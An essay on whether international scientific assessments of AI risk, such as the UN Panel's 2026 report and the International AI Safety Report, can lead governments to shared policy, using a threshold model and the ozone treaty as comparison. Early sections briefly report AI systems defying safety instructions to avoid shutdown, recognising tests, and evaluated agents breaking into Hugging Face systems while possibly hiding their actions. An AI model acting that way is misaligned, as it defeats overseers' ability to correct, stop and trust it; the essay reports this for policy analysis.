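# Can international scientific assessments of AI risk produce agreed policy readings?

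## What the assessments are and what an agreed policy reading would be

An international scientific assessment of AI risk is a report in which appointed experts review existing research for governments and set out what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Two are under way. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit in Britain in 2023, and a United Nations panel of 40 experts published its first report in July 2026. Governments set up both to inform policy but told them not to recommend any. The states that read the reports therefore have to work out the policy implications themselves. These states have different interests, and two of them are home to the companies that build nearly all the leading systems.

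The July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026) shows the difficulty in one sentence: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The Panel pointed to laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and to the growing ability of leading systems to recognise when they are being tested.

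A government could take that sentence as a reason to pause the most autonomous systems until the methods exist, because nobody should build a machine that nobody can reliably stop. Another could take it as a reason to fund research into the missing methods while development continues, because researchers need working systems to study. A third could decide to wait. If even the specialists have no reliable method of control, a law passed this year would oblige companies to use safeguards that may not work, and better evidence may be on its way. None of these governments would have misread the sentence. The Panel's wording also varies in a way that makes different readings easier. In a later chapter, on governance, the Panel writes that the same methods "remain underdeveloped", which sounds less alarming and suggests that more research is needed.

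Policy readings appeared on the day of publication. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to the UN's automatic transcript. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke next and declined to draw policy lessons of their own. When a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release, Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

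The press was less careful. In *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), The National reported that the UN Panel's report "urged" governments to strengthen international cooperation and invest in technical expertise. The closest passage in the executive summary is milder. It says that steps to close the gaps exist and that each requires sustained investment in the capacity of member states. This describes what closing the gaps would take, so a government with no wish to close them could accept it and do nothing. The newspaper had some excuse, though, because elsewhere the Panel wrote that agentic AI (systems that plan and act on their own) "demands action".

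In September the Panel returned to the subject of control in a short brief on one incident, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). AI agents under evaluation at the American developer OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Panel's default interpretation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and to hide what they do. Both can be true, but the first calls for better security practice and the second for reconsidering whether developers should keep training agents this way. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about whether one will occur as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

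### The climate model and the two AI assessments

The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, but scientists write its reports, assessing published research without conducting new studies. A full assessment takes most of a decade and fills three long volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on limiting emissions. Ministers mostly read the summary for policymakers at the front of each volume, a few dozen pages which government delegates approve line by line with the authors present. Many findings carry a likelihood stated in fixed terms, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Under IPCC rules, reports should be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, so the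 authors may describe a problem, the options for dealing with it and the consequences of each option, but may not recommend a policy.

Both AI assessments follow that rule. The Safety Report began at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the most advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. Its one-page mandate, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations. Bengio led 75 experts on the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024. The 75 included an advisory panel whose members came from bodies such as the US Commerce Department and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The writers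 admitted that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, named the IPCC as the report's inspiration in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The independent writers had final say over the text. They list some thirty countries and organisations that nominated advisers for this edition. The United States is not on the list, though they describe it as incomplete.

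The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, governs the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting at which the Panel presents its report. The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality, and the United States and China each have two. The Panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs such as the one in September. Its mandate excludes military AI, a large omission if the states whose agreement matters most are military rivals. Ressa told reporters that the members, who were appointed in February, wrote the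 preliminary report in about a month and a half. According to the Panel's page on the *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The two bodies overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two members of the UN Panel were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

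### Findings, readings and grades of agreement

A *finding* is a statement in an assessment about what is true or likely, made with whatever confidence the experts have in it. The sentence about missing control methods is a finding. A *policy reading* is a claim that a finding, once accepted, calls for a particular action. "Since nobody has reliable methods of control, governments should stop the training of more autonomous systems" is a policy reading. So is Guterres's "do not wait", although it doesn't specify what governments should do. An *agreed policy reading* is one that parties with different interests accept and are prepared to act on.

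Moving from a finding to a policy reading always requires premises that the finding does not contain. Arguing for a pause, for example, requires believing that a pause would reduce the danger, that its downsides would be smaller than the harm it prevents, and that no measure with smaller downsides would work as well. An assessment can supply evidence on some of this, but it cannot determine how much growth a government should give up for how much safety.

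States can therefore agree to different degrees, and a lower degree of agreement is easily mistaken for a higher one. They may agree on the finding that reliable control methods are missing. They may also agree on what it implies, for instance that companies should not deploy highly autonomous systems without some outside check. And they may agree to act, with each ready to impose that check on its own companies at its own expense. A government that agrees on the implication may still not act, because it lacks the votes at home or hopes that others will bear the cost.

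Publishing a report does not establish even the lowest of these grades. Ressa said at the launch that scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", and that she hoped governments could do likewise. But the UN Panel's 40 members were speaking for themselves. The Panel describes its text as a broad consensus, does not expect any member to endorse every point, and says it does not represent any government's views. The agreement so far is among experts, and it does not commit states to findings they dislike.

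The grades also do not always build on one another. Two governments could fund the same research on controlling AI agents, one because it fears a catastrophe and the other because its companies want products that follow instructions. They would agree on what to do but disagree about the danger. Such deals are common in diplomacy and often useful, but they are not agreed policy readings, because the assessment contributes little to them and a change in either side's commercial interest could end them.

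### A simple decision rule

A small piece of arithmetic shows how two parties can accept the same finding and part over the action. Let *p* be the probability of some harm, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the share of it that a given action would prevent, and *C* the cost of that action. The expected harm that the action averts is p × H × e. A party acts if this exceeds the cost:

p × H × e > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the probability above which the party judges the action worth its cost. This is its *action threshold*:

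p > C / (e × H)

In an example with invented numbers, two states both put the harm at H = 1,000, in whatever unit they use for costs, and both believe that a certain restriction on AI development would prevent half of it, so e = 0.5. They differ only in what the restriction would cost them, which is C = 10 for the state with a small AI industry and C = 50 for the state with a large one. The low-cost state's threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%, and the high-cost state's is 50 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. An assessment then puts the probability of the harm in one of three ranges, and both states accept it without reservation.

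| Finding (range for p) | Expected harm averted | Low-cost state, threshold 2% | High-cost state, threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 20% | 60 to 100 | acts | acts |
| 3 to 8% | 15 to 40 | acts | does not act |
| 1 to 15% | 5 to 75 | undecided | undecided |

If the finding is 12 to 20%, the whole range lies above both thresholds, and the two states reach the same policy reading although their interests differ fivefold. If it is 3 to 8%, the range lies between the thresholds and the states reach different readings. Further argument about the science will not resolve this, because they do not disagree about the science. If it is 1 to 15%, the range runs from below the lower threshold to above the higher one, so the finding does not determine either state's reading. Either state could pick a single number from the range, such as the midpoint of 8%, but the finding gives no reason to prefer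 that number, and each state can defend the end of the range that suits it.

So better evidence does not always bring states closer. If researchers learned that a range of 1 to 15% was too low and revised it to 12 to 20%, the revision would create agreement. If they instead narrowed it to 3 to 8%, they would expose a conflict that the wide range had hidden.

A threshold depends on both the party and the action, so even a single government may support some of the three responses to the control finding and reject others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research programme costs 1 and would prevent a tenth of the harm. Its threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%, so both states would fund it at probabilities far too low for the high-cost state to accept the restriction. Beliefs about *e* matter as much as costs. If the high-cost state thought the restriction would prevent a tenth of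 the harm instead of half, its threshold for the restriction would rise from 10% to 50%.

Real findings on AI seldom include these quantities. The control finding gives no value for *p*. In The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Bengio makes the point by saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%. The UN Panel gave no value for *e* either. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and called the evidence of their real-world effectiveness thin. Governments have to supply the missing values themselves, and their interests very likely influence the numbers they choose.

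The rule also leaves out things that matter to states, such as their attitude to risk. Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10, but a government may sensibly accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid a small chance of a disaster from which it could not recover. Its real threshold is then lower than the one the formula gives. A government that fears falling behind a rival may instead accept a gamble that the formula would rule out.

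Distribution is also missing, because *H* and *C* are single totals that don't show who suffers the harm or who pays. According to the UN Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A limit on very large systems would cost those two countries the most, while much of the protection would go to people elsewhere. Similarly, within a country, a measure can be well worth its cost to the nation as a whole and still fail because the companies that would pay for it have more influence than the households it would protect.

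For AI, the most serious omission is that each state's numbers depend on what the other state does. Suppose the restriction prevents half the harm if both states adopt it but only a tenth if one adopts it alone. For a state that expects to act alone, *e* falls to 0.1, and the thresholds rise from 2% and 10% to 10% and 50%. A finding of 12 to 20%, which was enough for both states in the table, is now enough only for the low-cost state, and a finding of 3 to 8% is enough for neither. The cost may change too, since a state that restricts its own developers while its rival does not may lose a competitive position it values. A state that is sure its rival will act may also be tempted not to, since it would avoid the cost and still get part of the protection.

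## The case that shared findings lead governments to the same policy

When the UN Panel published its report in July 2026, Guterres told reporters, "We can no longer say we did not know." He added in his written remarks (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026) that the Global Dialogue would begin "to turn science into shared action". China Daily (2026) quoted him urging leaders to use "this shared evidence to act together, and without delay". These remarks assume that governments disagree largely because they know different things, and that most of them will want the same things done once they have all seen the same evidence.

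Bengio holds a version of this view. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, he said policymakers must understand AI systems to act effectively, and that the Panel gives them a shared scientific foundation "to guide our collective way forward".

The idea is older than the Panel. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) that the first problem to fix was lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding". A week later, the two men and five others, including Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a body with no regulatory power whose research governments everywhere would trust, in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Their support is weak evidence for the theory, because several of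 them ran companies that regulation would bind, and putting understanding first would delay regulation.

Ho, Barnhart, Bengio and colleagues argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that international consensus on the risks could create a shared desire to reduce them. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues made the weaker claim that a shared picture of reality is an important first step toward collective action.

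Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wrote on the day of the launch that "shared scientific foundations are what makes durable action possible". She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups. Her main example is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments founded in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules and which contributed to a sharp fall in accident rates. The example shows the benefit of common rules, but it is weak evidence that science produces them, because countries that wanted their airlines to land abroad already had a reason to agree.

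The theory is most persuasive when the possible harm is enormous. In the earlier two-state example, a finding of 1 to 15% left both states undecided, because a harm of 1,000 put their action thresholds at 2% and 10%. If both put the harm at 100,000, the thresholds fall to 0.02% and 0.1%, and the same finding is enough for both to act because even 1% exceeds their thresholds. Action still costs one state five times as much as the other, but this no longer affects the decision. So if AI could cause a catastrophe that would strike every country, even an imprecise assessment would be enough to bring governments together if it convinced them that the danger is real and that the proposed action would reduce it. A government that doubts the catastrophe will not accept the higher estimate of harm.

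### How common evidence could change what governments do

Some policy disputes rest on ignorance, and shared facts can end them. Finlay compares today's AI regulators to people writing road safety rules without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Bengio said that when economists disagree about what AI will do to jobs, it is typically because they have different pictures of how capable AI will be in a few years. Two governments that differ for the same reason would move closer if researchers could narrow the forecasts. Researchers can't do that at the moment, and Bengio stressed at the same event that nobody knows how capable AI will be even six months ahead. He also separated truth from preferences, and shared facts can settle only disputes about truth.

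Shared findings can also change what each government expects the others to do. In the example where the restriction prevents half the harm if both states adopt it and a tenth if only one does, the high-cost state would need a probability of 50% before acting alone. Suppose the finding is 12 to 20%. The low-cost state's threshold for acting alone is 10%, so the high-cost state can work out that its rival will act in any case. By joining, it would raise the share of harm prevented from a tenth to a half, a gain of 0.4. Its threshold therefore falls to 50 / (0.4 × 1,000), or 12.5%, which is below nearly all of the range. This calculation depends on the high-cost state believing that its rival accepts the finding. When a public report goes to every government at the same time, each knows that the others have received it, which a private warning from a national intelligence service can't ensure.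 But a government still can't be sure that its rivals believe the report.

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term *epistemic communities* for the networks of experts that carry a diagnosis from researchers into ministries, in *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening article of a collection that ranged from banking to whaling. The members are professionals with recognised expertise. They share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what different policies would achieve, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Governments turn to such a network when a problem is so technical that they do not know what their own interests are. The experts interpret the problem for them, and some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view can outlast the politicians who first asked for it. Officials they have persuaded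 in one state then press the same view on other states.

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, found that such a network gathered information on the ozone layer and passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, as members alongside the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina. The closest candidate in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings begun in 2023. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the participants include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China, and they reached their most substantive consensus up to then at their third meeting, in Venice in 2024. These participants are eminent scientists, but the ozone network also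 had members inside the government that led the negotiations.

Haas's account supports the theory less than it first appears to, because his experts share values and a policy project as well as findings. They therefore bring ministries findings with a policy reading already attached. If governments then adopt the same policy, the experts' preferences may explain this as much as the facts do. Haas also conceded that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow such experts.

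A report's influence also depends on how governments regard it. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that scientific information is likely to affect action when the people who must act see it as salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of differing values and interests). They warned that efforts to improve one of these often damage another. Ho and colleagues expected this problem for AI. They wrote that broad representation of countries would make a panel more legitimate but could make meaningful consensus harder to reach on a subject this uncertain and controversial.

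The UN Panel was designed with a strong concern for legitimacy. Ressa said at the launch that the report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes nothing. She also called its contents the minimum that all 40 members agree on and "the floor of our concern". A text limited to that minimum is hard to dismiss as partisan, but it may omit the contested finding that a government most needs to make its decision.

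### The ozone case

The best evidence for the theory comes from the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 scientists first linked its depletion to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and electronics factories. They proposed that sunlight breaks CFCs apart in the upper atmosphere and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so small amounts do great damage. CFCs stay in the air for decades or centuries, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

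A decade of research made the hypothesis more credible without proving it. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) recounts that in 1985 scientists could not yet distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, but they predicted substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing. In March of that year governments signed the Vienna Convention, accepting that the problem was real and agreeing on a process for dealing with it, but not on any cuts. Also in 1985, British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and nobody could yet explain why.

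The evidence on ozone depletion was still incomplete when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that computer models had given varying and sometimes contradictory predictions, and that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. He said most scientists had regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly. The parties nevertheless agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs and then halve both over about ten years. For halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, they agreed only to a freeze.

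While the negotiators finished the text, a NASA-led expedition flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole. It found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, was abundant. This was strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole, but the results came out only after the signing. In March 1988 a wider review by NASA's Ozone Trends Panel raised serious doubts about whether the cuts agreed at Montreal were enough. Within weeks DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed a complete phase-out, and its managers later credited the science. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, is sceptical. He points out that the review neither proved the CFC theory conclusively nor recommended any particular policy, and that most companies that used CFCs kept opposing further cuts after reading the same evidence.

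The Protocol's drafters expected the evidence to change, so Article 6 required the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years from 1990, based on reports from expert panels. In May 1989 the parties endorsed four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the last two merged after 1990. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the first four reports for a working group that had been instructed to recommend amendments. It compared options that included keeping the existing Protocol and phasing out CFCs.

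The technology panel's findings were the most surprising. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in 1979 the Rand Corporation estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, at any price, while a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Ten years later, the technology panel reported that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

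Most of the panel's experts worked for companies that used CFCs. They met in groups that each covered one use, such as refrigeration or solvents, and judged specific replacements for specific tasks. The organisers excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators mistrusted after years of obstruction, until 1990. They also chose members with conflicting commercial interests, so that anyone who exaggerated a product's merits faced a competitor who knew enough to object.

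Beliefs about cost changed quickly in the electronics industry. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. Chemical companies expected a substitute to be very hard to find, and the American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a product made from natural ingredients could clean the boards instead. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

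| Meeting | Evidence available | What industrial countries agreed on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | Large losses predicted, none yet distinguishable from natural variation | No cuts |
| Montreal, September 1987 | Antarctic hole reported but unexplained, few substitutes ready | A freeze, then a 50% cut over about ten years |
| London, June 1990 | Hole linked to CFCs, cut of over 95% judged possible by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000 |
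| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Greater ozone losses observed, near-total elimination judged possible by 1995 to 1997 | Phase-out of most CFCs by 1996 |

### Did the science raise *p*, or did substitutes lower *C*?

Under the decision rule, a government may start to act because the probability of harm (*p*) rises or because the cost of acting (*C*) falls. In the two-state example, a new technology that cut the high-cost state's cost from 50 to 10 would lower that state's threshold from 10% to 2%. The state would then act on a finding of 3 to 8%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

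We cannot tell from the dates alone which happened with ozone, because the scientific findings became more worrying between 1987 and 1992, when substitutes were also improving. Comparing different uses of the chemicals is more informative. A given CFC does the same damage whether it escapes from a spray can or a refrigerator, so only *C* depended on the use. By the end of the 1980s, European aerosol makers, who could switch to cheap hydrocarbons, were well on the way to a 90% cut by 1990. In refrigeration and air conditioning, which lacked a ready replacement, consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

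Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) fit the same pattern. These replacements for CFCs also damage the ozone layer, though less, and chemical companies had invested heavily in them. In 1990 the parties set only a voluntary phase-out date of 2040 at the latest. By 1995 the technology panel judged a phase-out by 2015 feasible but too expensive, and the parties chose 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment.

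Governments that had the same panel reports also disagreed over when to phase out CFCs, and Falkner shows that their positions largely followed those of their companies. Before the London meeting, the European Community wanted CFCs gone by 1997, and the German producer Hoechst had said it could manage an early date. The United States preferred 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible. The governments settled on 2000. President George H. W. Bush had already promised an American phase-out by that year "provided that safe substitutes are available", a condition that makes the decision depend on *C*.

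The science still mattered. DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but revived the programme only in 1986, when the evidence against CFCs was growing and the company had come to support international limits. Without the rise in *p*, few companies would have had a reason to look for ways to lower *C*. On this evidence, the science persuaded governments that CFC use had to fall, and the cost of substitutes largely determined how fast it fell and in which uses.

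The first treaty also lowered *C* itself. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the technology panel's success mainly to the 50% cut that was already binding, since companies that had to comply wanted help and were willing to lend their best engineers. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* presents evidence that the Protocol's restrictions caused a substantial increase in research on alternatives. Agreement on a modest policy therefore came before some of the findings that made agreement on a stricter one possible, whereas the theory of shared findings expects the findings to come first.

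### Few producers then and now

The alternatives to CFCs did not look cheap before governments signed the Protocol, although many people now regard ozone as an easy case, with a handful of producers and cheap alternatives. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives eased the way for policy long before the signing. Even so, governments had been deadlocked for ten years, and the two most serious studies of the time had concluded that deep cuts were impossible. A sceptic who says today that nobody could restrain frontier AI at a tolerable cost may be right, but people said the same of CFCs and were wrong.

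The CFC industry had few major producers, as AI does. Thirteen CFC makers from around the world founded the joint programmes that tested the substitutes. Ressa said at the launch that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Concentration can make a common rule easier to accept. The first company to adopt a costly safeguard may lose business to the others, but none falls behind if they all adopt it together. An assessment that brings their engineers together could help them do so.

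The comparison fails because AI developers have more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs accounted for 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, whereas advanced models are the main business of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. DuPont could also expect to sell its customers the replacement. The equivalent in AI would be a training method that kept agents under reliable control without making them much less useful. A developer that owned such a method might well lobby for a rule requiring it, but the UN Panel found that reliable methods are lacking.

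Governments also had less at stake. A country that gave up CFCs before its rivals risked some money, but not falling behind in a technology with military uses. In the early and mid-1980s, the United States and Europe disagreed over whether to have a comprehensive treaty at all, and it was mainly the Americans who wanted one. By 1990, the deadlines they proposed were only a few years apart.

An AI version of the technology panel would also have trouble getting information. The ozone engineers could share what they knew because the fate of their companies seldom depended on the panel's conclusions, and *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that they held back when it did. AI developers compete over the methods such a panel would need to examine. Ressa said that outsiders learn only what the developers choose to share about how the systems behave in use. The ozone panels could rely on a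 treaty that already required companies to make cuts, but no treaty yet gives AI developers the same reason to help.

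## The case that shared findings leave the policy dispute open

Few environmental disputes have ended the way the CFC dispute did. Sarewitz (2004) argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that research meant to settle political disputes has often come with more controversy and gridlock. His examples include climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops.

Sarewitz attributes such disputes to an "excess of objectivity" rather than to bad science. A complicated problem yields more sound facts than anyone can combine into one picture, so everyone has to select, and people with different values select differently. On climate, the two sides can select different evidence without either getting the facts wrong. Someone who wants to cut emissions can cite models in which warming may make extreme weather worse, and an opponent can cite research that attributes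 rising losses from storms and floods to population growth and to where people build.

His example that most resembles an international assessment is a dispute among scientists. Oceanographers in California planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across long stretches of ocean, and biologists objected that the noise might harm whales. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor entirely rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objection. The oceanographers cared most about the measurement and the biologists about the animals, and the report's findings could not settle which mattered more.

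Sarewitz also claims that uncertainty tends to grow with the political stakes. For over a decade, research for the US Department of Energy put the flow of water through the rock at Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste store, at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, dry enough to meet the safety standard. Under political pressure, the department then dug a tunnel and sampled the rock directly. The samples held traces of nuclear weapons tests, so some water had travelled 300 metres down in less than fifty years, and seven outside experts then estimated the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results, so the true figure is still in doubt. But the case supports Sarewitz less than he thinks, because the controversy led to direct sampling, which improved the science even though the range widened.

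His remedy is to argue openly about values first. He points to the 2000 American presidential election. The certified margin in Florida was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted because they seemed to show too many votes or none. Experts could have studied those ballots for years, but the courts and politicians ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result. A newspaper recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid.

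Roger Pielke, a political scientist, made a related argument in *The Honest Broker* (2007) against what he calls the *linear model*, the belief that knowledge must come before action and can sometimes compel a policy. A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) describes his thought experiment. Fifty people are in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. They need to know when it will strike and how hard, and the answer more or less tells them whether to go down to the basement. If the same fifty people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion, no amount of new knowledge will bring the two sides together. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, describes Pielke's view that science can identify the best policy when the options are few and people broadly agree about values.

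Under the decision rule, everyone in the auditorium has an action threshold close to zero for a tornado, because they all see the same enormous harm and walking to the basement takes almost no effort. On abortion, people disagree about whether the outcome is a harm at all, so no value of *p* can settle the dispute. Losing control of advanced AI lies somewhere between these cases. Nearly every government would count it as a harm, but preventing it could require far greater sacrifices from some of them than walking to a basement does.

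### Whether the argument rules out agreement

The argument is that people choose between actions based on their values and costs as well as the facts, and that on a complicated problem, sound facts can support more than one action. An assessment changes the facts people have but does not change their values or costs. On this view, sharing an assessment will therefore not bring them to the same policy.

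The claim that values and costs enter into every choice is hard to deny. The claim about complicated problems is often true, and Sarewitz himself says "often". The premise that an assessment does not affect costs is weak, because the ozone technology panel changed what governments and companies believed about costs. Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would not follow in every case. In the earlier two-state example, a finding of 12 to 20% led both states to act, although one faced five times the other's cost. The argument therefore shows that facts are not enough for agreement, but it does not show that agreement is impossible.

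Sarewitz's choice of cases may also make the picture look worse than it is. He studied disputes already famous for gridlock, which leaves out questions that research settled quietly. In a note, he attributes the success on ozone partly to the discovery of a single main cause, and partly to a diplomatic climate that already favoured cuts and to DuPont's alternatives, which aligned the industry's interests with a phase-out. He thus concedes that states can agree once their interests align.

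The reviewer in American Scientist objected to Pielke's division on different grounds, arguing that new knowledge keeps moving questions from the abortion group into the tornado group. As people learned more about the climate, for example, they became less willing to treat heavy use of carbon as a private choice. The reviewer added that experts sometimes help by narrowing the options. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research proposed letting scientists experiment on embryos only up to 14 days old, a limit that people who disagreed about the moral standing of an embryo could accept.

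But Britain had a parliament that could turn the line into law, and in Florida both sides accepted that the Supreme Court would make the final decision. Countries have no equivalent institution for AI, and in February 2026 the United States, which has the largest AI industry, objected even to the body that would report the facts.

### The vote on the UN Panel

The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Save the Date*. The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's members and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other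 72 member states did not vote. Newsday (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said her country would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the Panel's members had not been selected transparently. Guterres said they came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates that three UN bodies had reviewed.

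Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the bloc asked the Panel for impartial advice "aimed at ensuring" fair and inclusive access to AI. It also said that international cooperation must give priority to capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI), along with affordable finance and technology transfer. China's own delegate urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The bloc had a policy before the Panel had published anything, and it wanted scientific advice that would serve that policy, much as Sarewitz would predict.

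There were no findings to dispute that day. Ukraine objected to one member, an expert nominated by Russia who, it said, had close links to Russian state institutions, but it supported the Panel's creation and joined the EU statement that welcomed it. The American complaint was about who should assess AI and on whose authority.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, repeated that complaint at the AI summit in New Delhi later in February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance has to be local because people's needs differ, and accused UN meetings such as the Global Dialogue of keeping up an atmosphere of fear. He also criticised policy that focuses on "speculative risks". This criticism comes closer to rejecting a finding, because it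 implies that nobody has shown the dangers to be real.

Yet US policy at home suggests that the government takes some of the dangers seriously. In the same speech, Kratsios said that people will trust AI only if policy safeguards their interests, backed a national law to protect children and workers, and announced work on standards for secure AI agents. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, his government also signed the summit's declaration, after not signing the Paris one the year before. In June the President signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before their release, which would be of little use to a government that thought the dangers imaginary. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order expressly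 rules out any mandatory licence.

Better evidence may persuade a state that doubts a finding, but a state that rejects the forum may accept the evidence and act on it alone. In that case, more evidence from the forum won't bring it closer to a common policy. Some states also use several forums at once. El Salvador, for example, co-chaired the 2026 Global Dialogue and in June joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

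### What governments put first

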